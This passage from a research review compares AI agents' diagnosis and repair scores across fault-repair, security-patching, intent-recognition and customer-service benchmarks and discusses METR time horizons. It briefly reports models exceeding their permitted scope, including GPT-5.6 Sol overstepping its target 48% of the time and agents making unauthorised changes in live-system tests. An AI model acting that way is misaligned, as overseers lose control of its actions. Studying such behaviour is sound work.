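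|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 | No | 61.5 | 78.5 | 6.7 | 23.7 |
| Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 51.5 | 61.1 | 11.9 | 21.5 |
| Stratus with Kimi K2.5 | No | 40.4 | 40.4 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Stratus with Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 38.1 | 41.9 | 11.4 | 15.2 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | No | 72.6 | 75.6 | 11.9 | 14.9 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 62.6 | 76.3 | 8.9 | 22.6 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | No | 70.0 | 63.7 | 16.7 | 10.4 |
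| Codex with GPT-5.4 | Yes | 59.3 | 61.9 | 13.4 | 16.0 |

Repair scores higher than diagnosis in six of the eight rows and lower in one. The order can differ between agents on the same problems. On the 34 problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench, without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed 70.6% and repaired 83.3%, while Codex diagnosed 76.5% and repaired 66.7%.

An agent can repair a failure it has misdiagnosed, because many symptoms have a standard remedy. It may also notice that the failure persists and try something else. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one.

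The order of the two submissions favours repair. The agent must submit its diagnosis before it begins the repair, so it gets no credit for finding the true cause later. Asking for a second diagnosis after the repair would show how much of the difference comes from this rule.

Knowing the cause still seems to help. Agents repaired 68% to 89% of the failures they had diagnosed correctly, compared with 22% to 62% of those they had not. Some of this difference is probably because failures that are easy to diagnose are also easy to repair. But the repair failed in 11% to 32% of the runs with a correct diagnosis, so there is a gap between diagnosis and action on the same case, although it is much smaller than in the telecom benchmark.

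### Cloud tests with low repair scores

Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) report almost the reverse in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* They injected faults into six services of a demonstration online shop and collected 302 incidents. The model receives logs, performance measurements and the state of the system from before, during and after the fault. It then names the faulty service and the type of fault, and chooses a recovery action and its target.

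The best models, which could retrieve related material before answering, named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but chose a valid recovery in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Naming one of six services is an easy form of diagnosis, since a random guess would be right one time in six. But even when methods identified both the service and the type of fault, they chose an invalid recovery 39.5% to 62.0% of the time.

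For example, a model may correctly diagnose that a service cannot look up the addresses of other services, but then propose restarting the service when it should repair the lookup.

The size of this gap depends on which recoveries the researchers accept. For each incident, they based the list of valid plans partly on the specification of the fault they had injected. They also tested plans on a live system, but counted a success only if the plan was already on that list. For one model, 146 of 302 plans passed both tests. Nobody knows how many of the rejected plans would also have restored the service.

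This is harder to settle because the researchers created the faults with Chaos Mesh, a tool that deliberately disrupts a running system. Clark and colleagues object to such tools because there is no defect to repair, and the disruption ends only when somebody stops the tool. Convention therefore partly determines which recovery counts as "correct."

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the lowest repair scores. Its agents look after a live system for 90 minutes while about 60 faults appear, with around six active at a time. The agents get no tickets, so they have to notice faults in a stream of alerts. To locate a fault, an agent must name the exact service and the file, setting or other item responsible. The best agent located 49.1% of the faults, but no agent repaired more than 2.4%.

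Limited time explains at least part of this. Each fault lasts between 4 and 12 minutes before the benchmark removes it, and later repairs do not count. The harness starts the agent once every two minutes and stops it after 110 seconds. In one run, Claude Code identified the affected service but then tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the harness rejected. It then returned to the previous version, which was the correct remedy, but only two minutes before the fault ended, too late for the service to recover.

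For comparison, Tian and colleagues included a simple script of fixed rules that uses no language model. It located 36.4% of the faults and repaired 2.4%, as many as any agent did, so the drop from locating to repairing is not unique to language models. One agent handled 16.7% of faults from start to finish in runs with only five faults and none in the full runs, although the shorter runs also differed in other ways.

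The table compares the three SRE studies that score both stages. The ranges cover the agents or models described above, in percent.

| Study | Diagnostic task | Score | Condition for a successful repair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Explain the cause after investigating | 38–73 | The live system is healthy and the fault is gone | 40–79 |
| Qi and colleagues | Name the faulty service from collected evidence | 91–100 | The action and target are on a list of valid plans | 37–60 |
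| Tian and colleagues | Name the exact service and item, with other faults active | 0–49 | The service recovers within minutes | 0–2 |

### Repairs that fail after the right steps

Fu and colleagues grade only the repair, but they also recorded what the agents did, which makes it possible to separate agents that never found the remedy from those that applied it and still failed. The study's 3,000 runs cover 20 failures in business and messaging software and ten combinations of model and harness, with models that include GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

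A run passes only if the service recovers while users continue to send requests. The repair must also last, for instance through a restart, and the agent must not damage data or change anything outside its permitted area. The best configuration passed 64.3% of its runs.

In 1,638 runs, the agent took every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of these runs passed. In 340 of the failures, the service had not recovered when the agent declared the job finished. Sometimes a queue of delayed requests was still clearing, or the fault had left duplicate records that the agent never removed. In another 329 failures, the agent failed a safety check, often by making a further change after the correct one. Some agents set a limit on database connections correctly and then raised it too far.

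These agents had found and applied the remedy, so their failures are hard to blame on diagnosis. A weaker test, such as whether the alert had cleared, would probably have missed many of these failures. The best agent's score is therefore not comparable with the repair scores from AIOpsLab or ITBench.

An agent's low score on a demanding test does not simply mean that the standard is impossible, because people can meet similarly demanding standards. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems and the best automated method repaired 17.9%.

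### Finding and patching software flaws

In software security, acting can be much easier than diagnosing. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents using 40 real flaws in 25 software systems, with up to three attempts at each task. Companies had paid outsiders between $10 and $30,485 for reporting these flaws.

In the detection task, the agent receives the code and a running copy of the system, with no hint about where to look. It must find a flaw and demonstrate it. In the patching task, the agent receives a description of the flaw and has to change the code. The patch succeeds if the known attack stops working and the software still passes its other tests.

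All eight agents scored higher on patching (35% to 90%) than on detection (0% to 12.5%). OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model had the highest detection score and tied for the highest patching score.

One of the flaws let users delete projects that belonged to other organisations. To find it, an agent has to notice that the code never checks which organisation the user belongs to. One agent fixed it by adding a single condition to an existing line. Finding the missing check among thousands of lines is much harder than adding it.

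Agents in the telecom benchmark also receive the diagnosis before they attempt the repair, yet their repair scores are low. Patching scores were probably higher because developers train models heavily on programming, the agents could run the code while they worked, and the grader accepted any patch that passed the tests. Scores also depended on the harness. The o3 model patched 90% of the flaws when it ran in Codex but only 35% when it ran in a simpler harness that the researchers built.

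Detecting a flaw differs somewhat from diagnosing a fault, though. An engineer with a ticket such as the one from Harbour Street knows that something is wrong and roughly where, while an agent searching for a security flaw may have no symptom to start from. When Zhang and colleagues told the agents the general category of the flaw, the total value of the flaws the agents found almost doubled, from $9,700 to $18,705. The comparison therefore shows that fixing a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one, but it is weaker evidence about explaining a visible failure.

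### Requests that models misread

The claim that models understand well and act badly also depends on the interface tasks, which Xiao and colleagues consider largely solved. *IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) found much lower scores on a wider range of tasks. It combined 49 existing datasets into multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. Some ask what a customer wants, while others ask why a scientist cites a paper or whether a news article is propaganda.

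None of the 20 models tested, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, reached 60% on the 12,909 test questions. The score combines precision and recall. The researchers estimate that people would score about 81%, based mostly on how often human annotators agreed in the original datasets.

The researchers built a harder set of 470 questions from those that all the open models had answered wrongly, so those models were bound to do badly on it. Every model scored below 25%, and 17 of the 20 did worse than random guessing.

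Training on similar questions raised scores by more than 30 points on the full test, so much of the difficulty may lie in learning how each dataset distinguishes its labels. Scores also improved in subject areas left out of the training, so dataset conventions are probably not the whole explanation. A company whose customers write about anything faces this difficulty, which an operator with a few well-defined request types, as in the telecom benchmark, mostly avoids.

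A failure that looks like poor execution can also come from misreading the request. *Auto-SLURP* (Shen and Shen, 2025) tested digital assistants on 100 commands, such as sending an email or playing a song. The assistants were built in four software frameworks, and all used GPT-4. In each one, separate agents interpreted the command, filled in times and places, chose a service and sent it the request.

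The assistants completed 21% to 46% of the commands. In three of the four frameworks, the agent that interpreted the command contributed to the most failures (54% to 69%). In the fourth, the agent that coordinated the others contributed to more than the interpreting agent did. These shares overlap because one failure can have several causes.

The researchers then tested a remedy in one framework by training a small Llama 3 model on 1,000 examples and using it to interpret commands. The assistant's success rate rose from 40% to 62%, although the agents that carried out the commands were unchanged. GPT-4 and Llama 3 are old models, so the failure rates are mainly of historical interest.

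### When the order holds and when it reverses

Diagnosis is much easier when somebody has already collected the evidence. Yan and colleagues tested this with 19 tasks in which the most informative command was unavailable, so the agents had to rely on indirect signs. With the direct evidence restored, Codex diagnosed 14 of the tasks correctly instead of 7, and HermesAgent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro diagnosed 9 instead of 3. Only Claude Code did no better, diagnosing 14 both times. The faults were the same in both conditions, so a model's diagnostic score depends partly on how much of the evidence someone else has collected.

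Acting becomes easier when the grader accepts any solution that works and the agent can see the result and try again. Clark and colleagues' agents had both advantages. GPT-4o also had them in the customer service simulator τ²-bench, where it did better than a judge's verdicts on its plans suggested.

These advantages shrink when a mistake does serious harm or time is short. Restarting a service repeatedly may eventually clear an alert, but it fails a test that also forbids interrupting customers. A repair that takes ten minutes fails if the limit is five. An operator that wants an agent to work unsupervised would normally impose both kinds of requirement, so acting may well be harder than diagnosing in practice, even if it doesn't appear so on benchmarks with looser rules.

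In the telecom benchmark, nearly all these conditions favour diagnosis. If the models had to query the base station for the evidence and could test their repairs on a simulator, acting might be easier than diagnosing for some of them.

A fairer measure is how often an agent fails to repair a fault it has diagnosed correctly. In the two studies that report this, the rate ranges from 11% for the best agent on live systems to 62% for the worst method when the repair had to be on a list of valid plans. Neither study gives the rate for human engineers.

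## Whether larger and newer models still show the gap

If the execution gap comes from a weakness in the models, it might shrink as developers change the architecture, add parameters or train a new generation. A new model often combines these changes, so their effects are hard to separate.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its sub-networks, while a dense model uses all its parameters. Xiao and colleagues claim that the mixture-of-experts design helps with tool invocation, based on a correlation of 0.87.

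Their own scores contradict this. Qwen3-235B, the mixture-of-experts model that they misclassify as dense, had the lowest tool invocation score of the eight models, at 45.5%. GLM-4.7, another mixture-of-experts model, had the second lowest, at 56.5%. Qwen3-32B, which is dense, scored 84.7%.

The published scores also do not give the reported correlation of 0.87, however the eight models are sorted into two groups. Counting both Qwen models as dense and the other six as mixtures of experts gives 0.49. Moving Qwen3-235B to the mixture-of-experts group, where it belongs, changes this to −0.11. The correct grouping is uncertain because some developers keep their designs secret, but a panel with perhaps one dense model could not show much about architecture.

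Even a real advantage in tool invocation would not necessarily help with repairs, as DeepSeek-V3.2's scores show.

### Size within a model family

Comparing models from one family isolates the effect of size better, because their training is usually similar. Shi and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and five of Qwen3 on their customer service benchmark. They report a logic score for each model, weighted 40% on how it classifies the customer's case, 40% on the SOP stages it lists and 20% on the action it chooses. For two of the six scenarios, they also report overall scores, which include the quality of the conversation.

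| Model | Logic score | E-commerce refund, overall | Logistics delivery, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.2 | 68.9 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8 | 69.1 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.7 | 67.6 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66.5 | 72.1 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.5 | 64.9 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6 | 64.7 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.7 | 51.9 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.6 | 63.8 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.0 | 67.9 | 58.8 |
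| Qwen3-235B | 64.9 | 66.7 | 64.8 |

The logic score rose with model size only up to 32 billion parameters in the older family and about 14 billion in the newer one. Qwen3-235B did no better than the dense 32-billion-parameter model, possibly because it uses only 22 billion parameters at a time.

Increasing model size helped a lot with logistics but hardly at all with e-commerce refunds, the scenario with the widest average gap. On refunds, the 72-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 3-billion-parameter one.

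These scores don't show whether the gap changes with model size, because Shi and colleagues do not publish separate classification and action scores for each model. The logic score rose by about 10 points from Qwen2.5-3B to Qwen2.5-72B. That rise could come entirely from a 26-point improvement in classification, which would widen the gap by 26 points, or entirely from a 52-point improvement in actions, which would narrow it by 52.

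Formatting errors can also account for most of the difference between a small and a large model. Llama 3.1 8B has a logic score of 37.4 and Llama 3.3 70B has 66.1, but 44% of the 8B model's replies were not valid output. If those replies scored zero, the valid ones averaged about 67.

In the telecom benchmark, the gap is 21 points wider for Qwen3-235B than for Qwen3-32B, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that operational ability does not grow in step with model size.

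But the larger model's low repair score is doubtful, because it may result from a mismatch with the expected format. The larger model also did far worse at tool invocation, which requires writing tool names and parameters in a set form, although it was slightly better at recognising intents and extracting entities. If a mismatch explains both low scores, comparing these two models doesn't show whether size affects the gap.

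### From one generation to the next

In Shi and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores four points higher on logic than DeepSeek-V3, which has the same number of parameters, and Gemini 3 Pro scores nearly six points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Qwen3-32B does no better than Qwen2.5-32B. In SOP-Bench, which tests models on written procedures from 12 business areas, Claude 4 Opus beat the newer Claude 4.5 models.

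Stronger models have since replaced all of these. Neither the telecom nor the customer service benchmark includes results for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. Most of the evidence on current models comes from tests of whether an agent can finish a long task, and these tests do not score the agent's understanding separately.

### How METR measures task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measurements of this kind. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, not the time the agent spends on it.

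METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or security to do the work, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each agent attempts every task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agent succeeds half the time when t = h, so h is its 50% time horizon. If b = 1, for example, an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

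One result bears on the view that small errors accumulate. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were random slips, equally likely in all tasks of that length, it would have succeeded in all six attempts on less than 2% of the tasks. So its success depended heavily on something about the task besides its length.

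Time horizons have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the time horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The interval is so wide because the suite had few tasks that the best models could not do. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. METR (2026) reports that it measured human times for just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. It later warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

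*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the one-week figure is rough.

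Each doubling of the time horizon is also not an equal gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming a fixed relationship between a task's length and its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, but rose steadily for longer ones. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

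### What a longer horizon means for repairs

METR's tasks are long but self-contained. The instructions specify the goal, a program can check the result, and the people whose times serve as the human baseline have no more context than the agent does. The telecom repairs, by contrast, are probably short but depend on the operator's conventions, which an agent cannot guess however long its time horizon is.

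A longer horizon weakens the case that accumulated errors cause failures in short procedures. An agent that often finishes a week of programming must make few uncorrected mistakes, at least in that kind of work. But METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so the figures for software cannot be applied to base stations.

METR's checks can also be too lenient. In its follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when graders judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests, so automatic tests of software can make models look better than they are.

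### Current models on long and open-ended work

Newer agents are better at long computer tasks. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The new model had about a fifth fewer failures, but it still missed more than a quarter of the total score.

The announcement also reports results from a test OpenAI built of whether a model goes beyond its permitted target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Unauthorised changes were one reason repairs failed in Incident-Arena, the test on live business software, so a model that stays within its limits should do better there.

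Strong models still sometimes fail because they misunderstand the task. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model solved some that no public model had solved. But it occasionally misinterpreted subtle instructions, and in a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR considered it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

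The November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed tests of AI systems and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Faisal, the staff rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Faisal also reports that the staff found none of the designs good enough to use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

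Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links this to training. Reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Telecom repairs could fit either description, because a simulator can confirm within minutes that an alarm has cleared, but finding out whether the repair will last may take much longer.

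Ordinary office work also remains difficult. The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Naam (2026) tries to measure the difference between benchmarks and real work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their models perform on tasks inside the companies. He estimates the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

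The comparison is indirect, because Naam converted the models' scores on Epoch's index into METR horizons instead of using METR's own measurements. A company's internal work is also messier and more dependent on context than METR's tasks, so these ratios do not mean that METR mismeasured its own tasks. They do suggest that a model's success on well-specified work is a poor guide to its success on work that depends on unwritten knowledge.

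### How a better model can look worse

In the study by Li, Krishnan and Padman, stronger models tended to make a larger share of their errors after a correct reading. This can happen even if models are getting better at acting. The table illustrates this with two invented models on the same 100 tickets, assuming that a model always fails a ticket it misreads.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
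| Misread, and failed | 50 | 5 |
| Read correctly, but failed | 20 | 12 |
| Read correctly, and repaired | 30 | 83 |
| Share of all failures that followed a correct reading | 29% | 71% |
| Failure rate on tickets read correctly | 40% | 13% |

The newer model repairs far more tickets and is much better at acting on what it has read, although most of its remaining failures are failures to act.

The gap in points can mislead in a similar way, because it widens whenever diagnosis improves more than repair does. In the telecom benchmark, models that were better at diagnosis had wider gaps, with a correlation of 0.85 across the eight models. A new model could repair twice as many faults as an old one and still have a wider gap.

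### The missing comparison

No study seems to have run older and current models on the same tickets, with the same harness and scoring, and graded both the diagnosis and the repair on every ticket. Comparing how often each model fails to repair the faults it diagnosed correctly could be misleading, because a better model also diagnoses harder faults, which may be harder to repair. Researchers could avoid this by comparing the models only on tickets that all of them diagnosed correctly.

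Xiao and colleagues said they would release their data and code, which would help researchers test each model with and without a page of the operator's rules. If accumulated errors cause most of the gap, current models should nearly close it without the rules. If the gap exists because models don't know the operator's conventions, even the newest ones should keep failing until they receive the rules.
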